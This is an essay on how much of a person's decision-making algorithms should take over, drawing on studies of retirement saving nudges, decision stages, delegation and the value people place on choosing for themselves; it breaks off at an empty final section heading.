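# How much of a person's reasoning should a machine do? Mental effort and agency in algorithm-assisted decisions

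## What does it mean for a machine to reflect on someone's behalf?

Reflection here means thinking a choice through by gathering options, forecasting how each would turn out and weighing them against what one cares about. Machine reflection is any part of that thinking that an algorithm does for the person. People deciding how much to save, which mortgage to take or which school to pick can now hand much of this thinking to software, which increasingly acts on the result as well. This mostly saves them time and effort, but they may lose control over the choice, the sense that it is theirs, and practice in judging.

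In 1998, a midsize American manufacturer hired an investment consultant because its workers were putting little into their retirement accounts. The company offered every eligible employee a meeting with him, and Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Save More Tomorrow*, report that 286 of the 315 accepted. The consultant used commercial software to compute a savings rate for each person. For most rank-and-file workers, that rate was the maximum the rules allowed, and he had learned that workers who heard that number tended to do nothing. So he first asked what each person could spare, and if someone was reluctant, he limited the proposed increase to five percentage points.

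Even so, only 79 of the 286 (28 percent) raised their savings at once. He offered the other 207 a plan designed by Thaler and Benartzi, in which they would commit now to saving three percentage points more from their next pay raise, and three more at each raise after that, and could leave at any time. Of these, 162 signed up, just over 56 percent of everyone he had met. The remaining 45 (16 percent) did neither.

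The people who joined had been saving 3.5 percent of their pay. After 28 months they were saving 11.6 percent, and *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2013) reports a rate of 13.6 percent after just under four years. Employees were not assigned to the plan at random, so other causes may have contributed to the rise. But a sudden desire to save more is an unlikely explanation, because the joiners had just turned down an immediate increase in their savings rate.

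In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) treat the trial as a preview of what algorithms could do for many kinds of choice. They care at least as much about how people's choices split as about the savings rate. A consultant using a single piece of software helped people at the same company reach three different answers, whereas an ordinary default, such as enrolling everyone at 3 percent unless they object, would have steered them all to the same one.

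The SECURE 2.0 Act, a 2022 American law, requires most new workplace retirement plans to enrol employees automatically and raise their contributions unless they opt out, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Nudges and Retirement Saving*. The law made scheduled increases the default but did not include the conversation. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income, because people change jobs, cash out their accounts and forfeit employer contributions. Automatic increases added another 0.3 percent, compared with the 1.8 percent suggested by a first calculation, according to *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. These results don't prove that the conversation works better, because the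 1998 savings rates cover only workers who stayed with the company and would probably also shrink under the same accounting.

### The actual choice and the considered choice

Ludwig and colleagues put their idea in a small piece of notation. A person has to make a decision, D, and how good it is for that person depends on X, which stands for preferences and circumstances. D(X) is the choice the person actually makes. D\*(X) is the choice the same person would make with all the information feasibly available at the time, a full understanding of it, and careful thought. The error is the gap between them:

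ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Suppose a worker saves 3 percent of her pay but would choose 9 percent if she thought it through. Her error is −6 percentage points. A colleague also saves 3 percent, but he is behind on the rent and would save nothing for now if he thought it through, so his error is +3 percentage points.

Economists who rely on revealed preference, the doctrine that people's choices show what they want, assume that the error is zero or close to it, so they would leave both workers alone. The designer of a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open, assumes that the error has the same sign for everybody, or at least that its average is large and in a known direction. If the nudge enrols both workers at 6 percent and neither opts out, her error shrinks from −6 to −3 while his grows from +3 to +6. He could opt out, but Ludwig and colleagues doubt that keeping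 the default reveals much, since people often accept a default without thinking about it or understanding it.

Recommender systems, the software behind film and shopping suggestions, use the choices of similar people to predict what a person will choose. Those predictions are a good guide only if similar people's mistakes cancel out once the system has enough detail about the person. If most workers in a person's position save too little, a system trained on their choices will recommend saving too little.

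Ludwig and colleagues drop all these assumptions. In their account, the error can be large and can differ in direction from person to person, and the algorithm is meant to reduce it for each of them. They call the target, D\*(X), reflective equilibrium, a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in 1971 for moral judgment. It does not require foresight, so a sensible investment stays sensible even if the market crashes a year later. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj finds this too convenient. *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* (Nagaraj, 2025) gives the example of a seventy-year-old who, after experience, rejects a choice that once passed every test of reflection, and asks whether the earlier or the later verdict should count. In practice, nobody can observe D\*(X) directly either, so any claim that an algorithm has moved someone closer to it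 needs a separate test.

In Rawls's account, people reach reflective equilibrium by going back and forth between general principles and particular judgments until the two fit. Ludwig and colleagues use the term for the outcome of that process, and make the reflecting itself optional. If the worker would have settled on 9 percent after a month of study and a machine gets her there in a minute, she has still reached reflective equilibrium in their sense, though philosophers dispute whether the choice is then still hers.

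They conclude in a footnote that algorithms could do "some (or much!)" of the reflection, so how much reflection is efficient becomes "a design choice". They add, "There is a tradeoff between cognitive economy and the benefits of agency." Cognitive economy is the time and mental effort a person saves by not thinking the choice through.

They do not work out the tradeoff. The word "efficient" implies that the effort saved can be weighed against the agency lost, but they offer no common unit for the two and no definition of agency. They also do not say whether the answer should be the same for choosing a school as for choosing a phone plan, or who gets to make the design choice.

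The main text also gives a reason to doubt that process and outcome separate so cleanly. An employee who does not know that her company has enrolled her in a savings plan finds less money in her account at the end of the month and may borrow to cover the gap. Even if her savings rate were exactly right, she would be worse off for not having understood it. Ludwig and colleagues add that people may respect a decision more if they have put effort into it. Nagaraj goes further, arguing that people value outcomes more and regret them less when they own the process, and that ownership predicts whether they stick with what they chose. If he is right, part of what the footnote classes as agency also affects outcomes, because a plan that people abandon is a bad plan even for someone who cares only about results.

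### The stages of a decision

A machine can take on different amounts of each part of a person's reflection. Engineers first described automation on a single scale from none to all. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level version for operating undersea equipment by remote control, and designers still build on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents that companies build for their own use, bases its levels of autonomy on that scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is more useful because it splits the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own scale, so a system can be fully automatic in one function and fully manual in another.

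Six stages are more practical for everyday choices. Nagaraj recalls that in middle school he used a magazine's decision tool to help his father buy the family's first car. The magazine scored every car on fuel efficiency, comfort and looks. Readers weighted each quality by how much they cared about it, multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results. The car with the highest total won. The magazine had taken over the early stages and left the weights to the family. Software can take over the remaining stages one at a time.

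| Stage the machine takes over | What it does | What the buyer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Lists the cars on sale within the budget | Reads up on them, estimates costs, weighs, picks, buys |
| Explaining them | Puts specifications and loan terms in plain words | Estimates costs, weighs, picks, buys |
| Forecasting | Estimates fuel, repairs and resale value | Weighs, picks, buys |
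| Weighing | Infers how much the buyer cares about cost, comfort and looks, and ranks the cars | Picks, buys |
| Choosing | Settles on one car | Buys |
| Carrying out | Orders the car and arranges the loan | Nothing, unless the buyer asks to look |

The gains from handing over an early stage can be large. In New York City, 47 percent of people with a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. Ludwig and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, and missed appearances fell by 7 percentage points. A language model rewrote the original form just as plainly in a few seconds, though Ludwig and colleagues did not test whether its version gets people to court. They also cite forecasting research on pretrial release, where a judge has to predict whether a defendant will skip court or be re-arrested. Better predictions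 could cut crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut detention by over 40 percent without increasing crime.

Weighing is a different sort of task. A car's fuel consumption is the same for every buyer, but how much it should count against comfort depends on the buyer, who may never have put that preference into words. A machine can help by removing a known mistake from the person's reasoning, without supplying the weights or making the decision. One of Ludwig and colleagues' examples is an old study of the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of spending more on a failing project because one has already spent so much. In that study, 85 percent of the students would have paid to finish an aeroplane that a competitor had already bettered. Given the same problem, the language model GPT-4o advised ignoring the money already spent and judging only what the next dollar would buy.

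The early stages can still limit a person's choice. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) warn in *Safeguarding Autonomy* that users may assume a system has shown them every option. A car buyer, for example, might not consider a car the system left off its list.

A machine also doesn't have to take over the stages in order. In the 1998 trial, the first and last stages were automated and people handled the ones in between. Software did the forecasting, a human consultant found out what each worker could bear, the worker chose, and the payroll department made the increases without anyone having to think about them again.

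### Coach, advisor and delegate

Three common arrangements of these stages are called the coach, the advisor and the delegate. A coach asks questions or comments on a plan the person has drafted, but makes no proposals itself. An advisor recommends a choice, and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. A delegate decides and acts.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) set precise rules for the coach, advisor and delegate in an experiment where groups of three people traded coloured chips. The coach gave feedback on an offer after the player had composed it, and the player could ignore the feedback. The advisor proposed an offer, or an answer to someone else's, with its rationale, and the player could revise the proposal before sending it. The delegate composed and sent the offer itself, and the player could read the rationale but could not veto or change anything. The same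 language model powered all three, so the roles differed in who proposed and who decided, not in the model's ability.

Ordinary products also fill these roles. Most chatbots are advisors by default, producing an answer that the user can take, edit or throw away. Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode are coaches, which prompt the user to reason first. ChatGPT Agent and Gemini's Agent Mode are delegates, although Zhu and colleagues say only that these products act without approval at each step, which is a looser definition than the one in their experiment.

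A machine can also act as something between an advisor and a strict delegate. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user and imagine the same agent handling one request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, under different roles. As operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. As collaborator, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take any of them back. As consultant, the user answers the agent's questions about what to look into but no longer does the work. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs permission for something risky, and an observer can only watch. They mainly argue that a developer can choose the user's role separately from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every step.

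It is easy to underestimate how much reflection an advisor takes over, because the buyer still makes the final choice. To recommend one car, the advisor must first rank the cars using some set of weights for their features, whether or not the buyer ever sees those weights.

### Three senses of agency

Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that improve decisions "while preserving agency". Preserving agency can mean at least three things: that the person keeps the final say, which economists call the decision right; that the choice rests on the person's own reasons; or that the person remains able to judge such matters without help.

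Philosophers have long drawn similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) cites Joel Feinberg's list of four meanings of autonomy, including a capacity to govern oneself and a set of rights that express sovereignty over oneself. It also separates conditions of competency, such as rational thought and self-control, from conditions of authenticity, which concern whether the desires a person acts on are really their own. Usage is not settled, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues divide autonomy into authority, authenticity and agency, and define agency as the intention behind an act.

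Research on AI assistants raises the same distinctions. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not give a user control over the action the AI carries out. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for chatbots, includes cases in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and scores the model higher if it declines. The concern in these cases is "sourcehood", the degree to which people are the ultimate source of what they do. A user may lose some sourcehood even if they could have ignored the model's answer.

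Having the final say, having a choice rest on one's own reasons, and being able to make it unaided do not always go together. Suppose a woman follows her navigation app to work every day. She has the final say because she can ignore the app at any corner. But it picks the fastest route, and with a moment's thought she would have taken the road along the river, so the route does not rest on her reasons. After some years, she can no longer find the way without the app. Her neighbour takes a taxi, asks for the prettiest route because he is in no hurry, and reads his newspaper while the driver decides every turn. The route still follows from what the neighbour cares about, and he could have driven it himself because he grew up in the town.

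The workers in Save More Tomorrow had the final say, since they could leave the plan at any time. Thaler and Benartzi say the plan works because few people get around to leaving, which raises some doubt about how far the later increases rested on the workers' own reasons. Only four of the 162 workers left before the second pay raise. Another 29 left between the second and the third, and most of them worked for a single supervisor, who apparently disapproved of the plan.

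## What does it cost a person to think a choice through?

A woman whose employer offers four health plans spends two hours one evening comparing them. The work is tedious because she has to guess how often she will see a doctor and then apply each plan's rules to that guess. She doesn't get round to her car insurance, which renews the next morning at a higher price. The comparison took time and unpleasant effort, and it kept her from thinking about something else.

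Time and mental effort don't always rise together. Waiting on hold for an insurer takes time but hardly any thought, while a hard choice can wear someone out in ten minutes. If software halves the woman's evening by copying the prices into a table, it saves her an hour of easy work but none of the hard thinking.

The two costs may also overlap. Psychologists have not settled why mental effort is costly. One theory, discussed in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024), is that effort spent on one task cannot go into another. If effort feels bad because of what it keeps a person from doing, adding the unpleasantness to the neglected car insurance counts the same cost twice. Another theory is that effort takes a biological toll on the brain systems that control attention and action, in which case the two costs are separate.

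### Does thinking feel bad?

Researchers had mostly inferred that effort is unpleasant from people's tendency to choose easier tasks. David and colleagues instead looked at what people said they felt, pooling 170 samples in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, ranging from sorting sounds to flying a simulated fighter jet. Straight after finishing, everyone filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how a task felt. David and colleagues measured mental effort with the question "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" and negative feeling with a question about how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the person was. Both used a scale of 0 to 100.

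Tasks that took more effort were also more frustrating, with average frustration 0.85 points higher for each extra point of average effort. The average frustration score was only 34.6, which suggests that the tasks were mildly unpleasant on the whole. The 0.85 figure comes from comparing group averages across tasks, so it does not show that any one person feels worse when thinking harder, although David and colleagues note that some earlier studies do show this.

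The researchers had expected the link between mental effort and frustration to be weaker for people with more education or experience, and for tasks with feedback or real consequences. Of the 15 characteristics they checked, only the continent made a clear difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia, though still strong. They also found no sign that effort was less frustrating when people could use their own judgment about how to do the task. If that holds for everyday choices, being in charge of a decision does not make it less frustrating to think through.

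An obvious objection is that millions of people play chess. David and colleagues answer that players enjoy winning, improving and feeling competent, and put up with the effort for those rewards. They concede that none of the studies varied effort deliberately, so people may have judged a task hard because it had annoyed them. They also concede that most participants earned the same however demanding their task was, so those with harder tasks may have resented the pay more than the thinking.

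In a reply in the same journal, *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely someone is thinking. A person struggling with a badly designed form and a person absorbed in a good puzzle could both report working hard. They also doubt that the 358 tasks included thinking that people start on their own. For that kind of thinking, theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite result, that more effort goes with less negative feeling.

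David and colleagues had partly anticipated the second point, since they found no weaker link in tasks that offered the freedom and feedback that are supposed to make work enjoyable. But a researcher had still set those tasks, so the objection stands. How much it matters depends on the choice. Few people compare health plans for fun, and for a chore like that the meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that thinking is a burden worth reducing. But for someone who loves cars and spends a month of evenings reading reviews, a machine that picks the best car in a minute may be taking away a hobby.

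Effort can also make its result seem more valuable. In a Radboud University article about the meta-analysis, Bijleveld says that generative AI can spare people a lot of annoying brainwork, but that the results will then be less rewarding because they took less effort. This fits long-standing research on effort justification, the tendency to value a goal more after suffering for it. The tendency doesn't improve the chosen health plan, so it is a weak reason to do the work oneself, unless valuing the plan more also leads the person to stick with it.

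### What people give up to avoid considering a choice

Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, used small sums of real money to test what people would give up to avoid thinking, which questionnaires don't reveal. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them 18 investment problems. In each problem, a participant received $2.25 and had to put $2 of it into one of several options. Twelve problems offered a sure payment and four coin flips. In one of these, the sure payment was $2, the least risky coin flip paid $3 or $1.50, and the riskiest paid $6 or nothing. Four other problems offered a sure payment or long shots, such as a 0.25 percent chance of $100. The remaining two were attention checks with an obviously best answer. The results cover the other 16 problems and the 674 people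 who passed both checks.

Everyone went through the problems twice. In one round, participants had to choose for themselves and pay $0.25 each time. In the other, they could either pay the same fee to choose or let someone called Pat choose for free. Pat was another Mechanical Turk worker, whom the researchers had selected for making the most common choices in an earlier version of the study. Participants knew this, but they never saw Pat's choices and learned how the investments turned out only at the end. Since delegating was free, anyone who paid to keep a choice must have wanted to make it themselves.

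The researchers randomly varied what a person had to do to keep a choice. One group did the round without Pat first, and if they later kept a choice, the computer carried out their earlier pick. A second group also did that round first but had to pick again if they kept a choice. A third group started with the round that included Pat, so to keep a choice they had to consider the problem for the first time.

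| Had the person already worked through the problem? | What did keeping the choice require? | How often did people let Pat choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing more, because the earlier pick stood | 31% |
| Yes | Picking again | 46% |
| No | Considering the options and picking | 55% |

Dykstra and colleagues attribute these differences to consideration cost, the time and effort a person spends looking at the options and picking one. The fee, the options and Pat were the same for everyone, and nobody had learned anything about Pat's picks or the outcomes. If people knew their own preferences instantly and without effort, they should have given up the choice equally often in all three groups. The rise from 31 to 46 percent is the stronger evidence, because both groups had already worked through the same problems. The further rise to 55 percent could have another cause, since people who have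 seen a problem before may be surer of what they want.

One detail doesn't seem to fit this explanation. About half of the people who had to pick again could see their earlier pick on the screen. They could have repeated it with almost no thought, yet they let Pat choose 49 percent of the time, about as often as the people without the reminder (45 percent). Perhaps a pick that is already in place feels like a possession, which people are reluctant to give up.

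A follow-up experiment addresses that possibility by using only people who were new to the problems and had no earlier pick to protect. In one version, people who handed a problem to Pat did not have to pick an option themselves. In the other, they still had to pick one, because the computer would draw two problems and use everyone's own choice on those. People gave up the choice 52 percent of the time when this spared them the thinking, and 43 percent when it did not. So consideration cost has an effect of its own, though the 9-percentage-point gap is smaller than those in the main experiment.

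The burden of thinking a choice through seems to be effort more than time. People who had to pick again spent 17.0 minutes on the study, and people whose earlier pick stood spent 17.5. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary how long a choice took, and people who let Pat choose more often may have saved time.

Participants did care who would choose for them. In another experiment, where Pat was the worker with the least common choices, people gave up the choice 17 percentage points less often. When the alternative was a random draw from the options, they gave it up 21 percent of the time if their earlier pick would stand and 36 percent if they had to consider the problem afresh. When they could see what Pat had picked, the shares were 60 and 68 percent. These shares were high partly because Pat's pick often matched the participant's own, and few people will pay a quarter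 for an option they would get anyway.

It is less clear how far these results apply to machines. Pat is a person who knows nothing about the participant and gives no reasons, whereas a machine might have a lot of information about its user and give reasons for its choices, and people might trust it more or less than they trusted Pat. Most of the payoffs were a few dollars. People have a much stronger reason to think about a mortgage, but choosing one also takes much more thought. People also differ in how much risk they want, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those who let Pat choose were worse off for it.

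The experiment also doesn't put a dollar figure on the effort of thinking. People who let Pat choose saved the fee as well as the effort, and some may have done it just for the quarter. The researchers would have had to vary the fee to measure how much people value being spared the effort. That amount would also differ from the control premium, which is the money people give up to make a decision themselves, over and above what making it earns them.

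Dykstra and colleagues conclude that managers and policymakers who want people to accept someone else's choice should step in before people have worked out what they would choose themselves. If people treat software as they treated Pat, they will more readily accept a health plan that an assistant recommends before they have looked at any than one it recommends later, even if the plan is no better. Requiring people to make an active choice could also backfire, because having to pick again made participants more willing to hand the choice over.

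Designers may also misjudge who wants to be spared the choice. Dykstra and colleagues asked other people to predict who would let Pat choose. The predictors expected women to do so 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men, but the actual difference was 5 points when participants were new to the problems and zero when their earlier pick stood. The predictors also expected people without a college degree to give up the choice more often than graduates, but there was almost no difference.

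### When it makes sense to think less

Giving up a choice to save effort can be sensible. Suppose a quick guess picks the cheaper of two phone plans 80 percent of the time, and an hour of comparison picks it 95 percent of the time. If the wrong plan costs $20 more, the hour saves 15 percent of $20 on average, or $3, and most people would rather have the hour. If the choice is between two mortgages and the wrong one costs $2,000 more, the same improvement is worth $300. Researchers define the value of computation as the expected gain from thinking minus the value of the time and effort it takes.

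Working out how much thought each choice deserves would itself take a lot of thought. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, use this problem to explain why people might have two systems of thinking, as many psychologists believe, one fast and prone to error and the other slow and more accurate. They ask how many systems a mind should have. With more systems, it can match its effort more closely to the problem, but it also has to spend more time and effort deciding which one to use. The best number therefore depends on how much the problems vary and how hard it is to tell which system each one needs.

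They find that it is best, under a plausible range of conditions, to have a fast system that does not deliberate and a slow one that does. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), examined a single choice between two alternatives and a problem that required planning ahead under uncertainty. Whenever two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate.

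On this account, thinking fast is better when the extra accuracy of thinking slowly is worth less than the time and effort it takes. That doesn't mean people think fast only when they should. A worker who has never thought about her savings rate may be treating a decision as large as a mortgage as if it were as small as a phone plan. When a machine can do the slow comparison in a minute, the comparison becomes worthwhile for many choices that were too small to justify an hour. But the person then has to decide when to ask the machine and how carefully to check its answer, which also takes some thought.

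### Deciding once instead of every time

People can also save effort by settling in advance how they will handle a whole class of choices. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) use that term for choosing a strategy that avoids an ordinary decision or makes it easier. They list rules, defaults and delegation among these strategies.

A rule settles nearly everything beforehand. In one of their examples, a person who pays cash whenever a bill is under $50 has nothing to think about at the till. Rules are worth making when similar choices keep coming up. If planning the week's meals takes twenty minutes, that adds up to more than seventeen hours a year, and someone who spends three hours drawing up a fixed rota saves about fourteen hours in the first year. But a rule will get some cases wrong, as when a flat ban on dogs in restaurants keeps out a police dog looking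 for a bomb.

A default, which Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call a presumption, applies unless there is a good reason to depart from it. In Sunstein's 2023 version of *Second-Order Decisions*, a family agrees to go on holiday where it went last year unless it has a special reason to try somewhere new. The family does not need to list the possible reasons in advance, but it may still have to think when one comes up. The family chose its own default, whereas with automatic enrolment in a savings plan, someone else has done the earlier thinking, and the workers may not know what it was.

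Delegation mostly moves the effort to someone else. Sunstein used to ask a friend, a behavioural economist, where he wanted to have lunch. One day the friend said he hated choosing and told Sunstein to decide, so Sunstein had to pick the restaurant. Such delegation can be unfair, as when a husband leaves every household decision to his wife. Handing the choice to a machine avoids putting the work on another person.

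Delegating still takes some thought, because the person has to find a trustworthy delegate and guard against its mistakes. Sunstein suggests that the delegate could act only as an advisor. This gives the person more protection, but they then have to consider each recommendation, which brings back some of the effort that delegating saved.

When a person knows too little to set a rule and has nobody suitable to delegate to, small, reversible steps can help. Someone unsure about becoming a lawyer can take night classes and put off the larger decision until she knows more.

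People also combine these strategies. The workers in Save More Tomorrow used both a default (the schedule of increases) and a delegate (the payroll department). Similarly, a person who tells a shopping agent to reorder groceries, stay under $100 a week and never buy anything with nuts is using two rules and a delegate.

Sunstein's test for choosing among the strategies is to minimize the combined burden of deciding and of making mistakes. He warns that these burdens can't simply be added up, because deciding can involve boredom, anxiety, guilt and expected regret, which can't all be measured on one scale. He treats responsibility as a separate matter. People sometimes want to make a decision themselves, or hand it to someone else, even when that would lead to a worse decision.

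## How much do people value deciding for themselves?

The control premium is hard to measure because keeping control of a decision often brings better results too. A woman who insists on choosing her own health plan may expect to pick a better one than her employer would, or she may want to be the one who picks even if she ends up with the same plan. Only the second reason counts towards the control premium. Observers who see her refuse help can't tell which reason she has, because they don't know how well she thinks her employer would choose.

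### Separating control from its results

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, avoided this problem with a two-part experiment. Their main results cover 69 people, mostly students in Zurich, who played the principal, the person who starts out with the right to decide. Each principal played ten games, each with a different partner, called the agent.

In the first part, the delegation game, whoever holds the decision right picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more points, and only the person who decides pays for it. In most of the games, the principal earns more from one project and the agent earns more from the other.

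The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, without knowing what effort the agent has chosen. If the agent's effort is at least that high, the agent's choices count, and otherwise hers do. If she sets the minimum too low, she could lose the decision to an agent who puts in less effort than she would accept, and if she sets it too high, she could be left with a decision she would rather have handed over. Her best answer is therefore the effort at which she would be equally happy to decide herself or let the agent decide, whatever she expects the agent to do.

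Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) later repeated the experiment, and their paper, *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, illustrates it with made-up choices. The principal's favourite project pays her 220 points if it succeeds, the agent's favourite pays her 190 if it succeeds, and a failed project pays her 100. She picks her favourite with an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points, and sets the agent's minimum effort at 40.

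| | Chance of success | Her points if it succeeds | Her points if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the right | 50% | 195 | 75 | 135 |
| An agent who just meets her minimum decides | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |

In the second part, the researchers turned the same payoffs into plain lotteries and showed them to the principals, without mentioning the game or revealing that the lotteries came from the principals' own choices. Each lottery also paid another participant what the agent would have received, so a principal who cared about the agent's earnings could still take them into account. For each lottery, the principal named the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. The computer then drew a sure payment at random. She received it if it was at least as high as the amount she had named and played the lottery otherwise, so she had nothing to gain by misstating that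 amount.

Suppose she prices the first lottery at 140 points and the second at 160. In the game, she was equally happy with either, but as plain lotteries, the one from keeping the right is worth 20 points less to her. The right itself must have made up the difference:

140 + value of the decision right = 160

Her control premium is 20 points, or about 14 percent of what the first lottery is worth to her.

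On average, the real principals valued the lotteries from delegating 16.7 percent more than the lotteries from keeping the right to decide. In expected points, the lotteries from delegating were worth only 7.1 percent more. About 83 percent of the principals put a positive value on the right. When the researchers doubled all the payoffs, the premium for keeping the right roughly doubled too, so it was not a small fixed sum.

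Bartling and colleagues found that people valued control more when their interests aligned with the agent's than when they clashed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that choosing at someone else's expense is unpleasant. Korting (2019) reports in *Taking a Load Off* that the premium was 18 to 26 percent in the two games where both players earned the same from either project. Those games are probably the better guide to a choice such as a savings rate, where nobody else loses out.

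The researchers also tested other explanations. People who think they can influence luck might overrate a lottery they are involved in, but 91 percent of the principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that determined their payoffs. Principals who were more averse to losing money did not value the right more. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out because the game was so complicated, although the principals adjusted their minimums in the expected direction when the payoffs changed.

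### How large is the premium?

In a simpler task, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. If participants had always bet on the answer they thought more likely to be right, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) puts the cost at 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings.

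Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether such people are merely overconfident. Fifty participants chose between pairs of coloured shapes, one of which would earn them £10. No rule made one shape better than another, so each guess was worth £5 on average. Participants could instead hand the choice to an algorithm after seeing its success rate and fee. Someone interested only in money would have done so whenever the algorithm offered more than £5 on average. The participants waited until it offered £8.15, which is £3.15 more.

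They overrated themselves a little, believing that they picked the right shape 57 percent of the time. Correcting for each person's belief lowered the premium to £2.50, so overconfidence explains only about a fifth of it. In another round, a wrong choice lost them £10 and a right one lost them nothing. People kept the choice just as often, even though giving it up could have given them someone else to blame for a loss. The corrected premium in that round was £3.53.

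A premium of £2.50 is very large for a guess worth about £5, but it applies at the point where a typical participant was torn between choosing and delegating. Most offers were not close to that point. Across all first-round choices, participants earned an average of £0.71 less per choice than they could have.

Korting wanted to know why few American households let their electricity company switch off their air conditioning at peak times in return for a reward. Suppose an hour of cooling is worth $3 to a household. The household pays $0.75 for the hour on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth the company switches the cooling off. If the household cares only about cooling and money, it should be equally happy to pay a flat fee of 0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3, or $0.975, for a guaranteed hour every day. If it would pay $1.10, the extra 12.5 cents, or about 13 percent, is its control premium.

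In the laboratory, Korting replaced the cooling with extra time on a word-search puzzle. Participants offered flat fees 9 to 32 percent higher than predicted for someone who doesn't care about control, and 76 percent of them showed a positive premium. However, participants who lost control lost the chance to buy more time, and nobody else took over the decision. Korting adds that the reasons participants gave are consistent with overestimating the value of that chance, so some of the premium may have been a miscalculation.

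In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed the practical benefit of choosing by offering people two lotteries they liked equally. To find such pairs, they asked each person to make ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting one lottery each time until they could estimate when the person would like both equally. They then measured what the person would pay to choose between the lotteries in such a pair rather than leave the choice to someone else.

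The 1,422 participants were willing to pay an average of 5.0 percent of the lotteries' expected value to choose for themselves. People don't always choose consistently, so the two lotteries may not have been exactly equal for everyone. But among the half of participants who chose most consistently, the average was 5.6 percent, and any remaining benefit from choosing was worth less than 1 percent.

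| Study | Who decided if the participant did not | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Another participant | 16.7% of the lottery's value to the participant (18–26% with no conflict of interest) |
| Owens and colleagues | A partner, through a quiz answer | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | An algorithm | £2.50 on a guess worth about £5 |
| Korting | Nobody, as the option disappeared | 9–32% of the predicted flat fee |
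| Freundt and colleagues | Another person | 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers divided by different amounts. This matters a lot for larger decisions. Suppose someone is borrowing $200,000, and the wrong mortgage would cost $2,000 more than the right one. Five percent of the loan is $10,000, while 5 percent of the difference is $100. Freundt and colleagues' participants paid to choose even though their options did not differ in value, so the premium can't depend only on the difference. But it is hard to believe that anyone would pay $10,000 to choose between two equally good mortgages. The stakes in these experiments were at most about a day's earnings, too small to settle the question.

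People also vary widely around these averages. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 53.8 percent of participants would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose. The first group offered an average of 14 percent of the expected value, and the last group offered 9 percent. A designer who gives everyone the same amount of control will therefore displease many people.

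It may be hard to tell in advance who wants control. Freundt and colleagues found no link between what people would pay to decide for themselves and their answers to standard questionnaires about how much control and freedom they feel they have. In an earlier version of the study, *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (2023), they also reported that this preference was spread similarly across age and income groups.

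### Is the premium a benefit or a mistake?

People may pay a premium to make a choice themselves because they enjoy making it. The premium is then like the price of anything else they enjoy, and a machine that chooses for them takes that enjoyment away. But if they pay because they misjudge what control will bring them, letting a machine choose could leave them better off.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues believe that their participants knew how well they were delegating. At the end of the study, participants estimated how often they had made the right decision about delegating, and on average their estimates were close to the truth. But this is weak evidence about individuals, since the correlation between a person's estimate and their actual performance was only 0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses.

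The same researchers speculate that people may have learned to value choosing in general because the things they pick for themselves usually suit them better than the things others pick for them. That habit would mislead someone whose software chooses better than they do. Choosing also teaches people which actions lead to good results, so a person who keeps a small decision may gain something beyond the payoff from that decision.

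### When the other chooser is a machine

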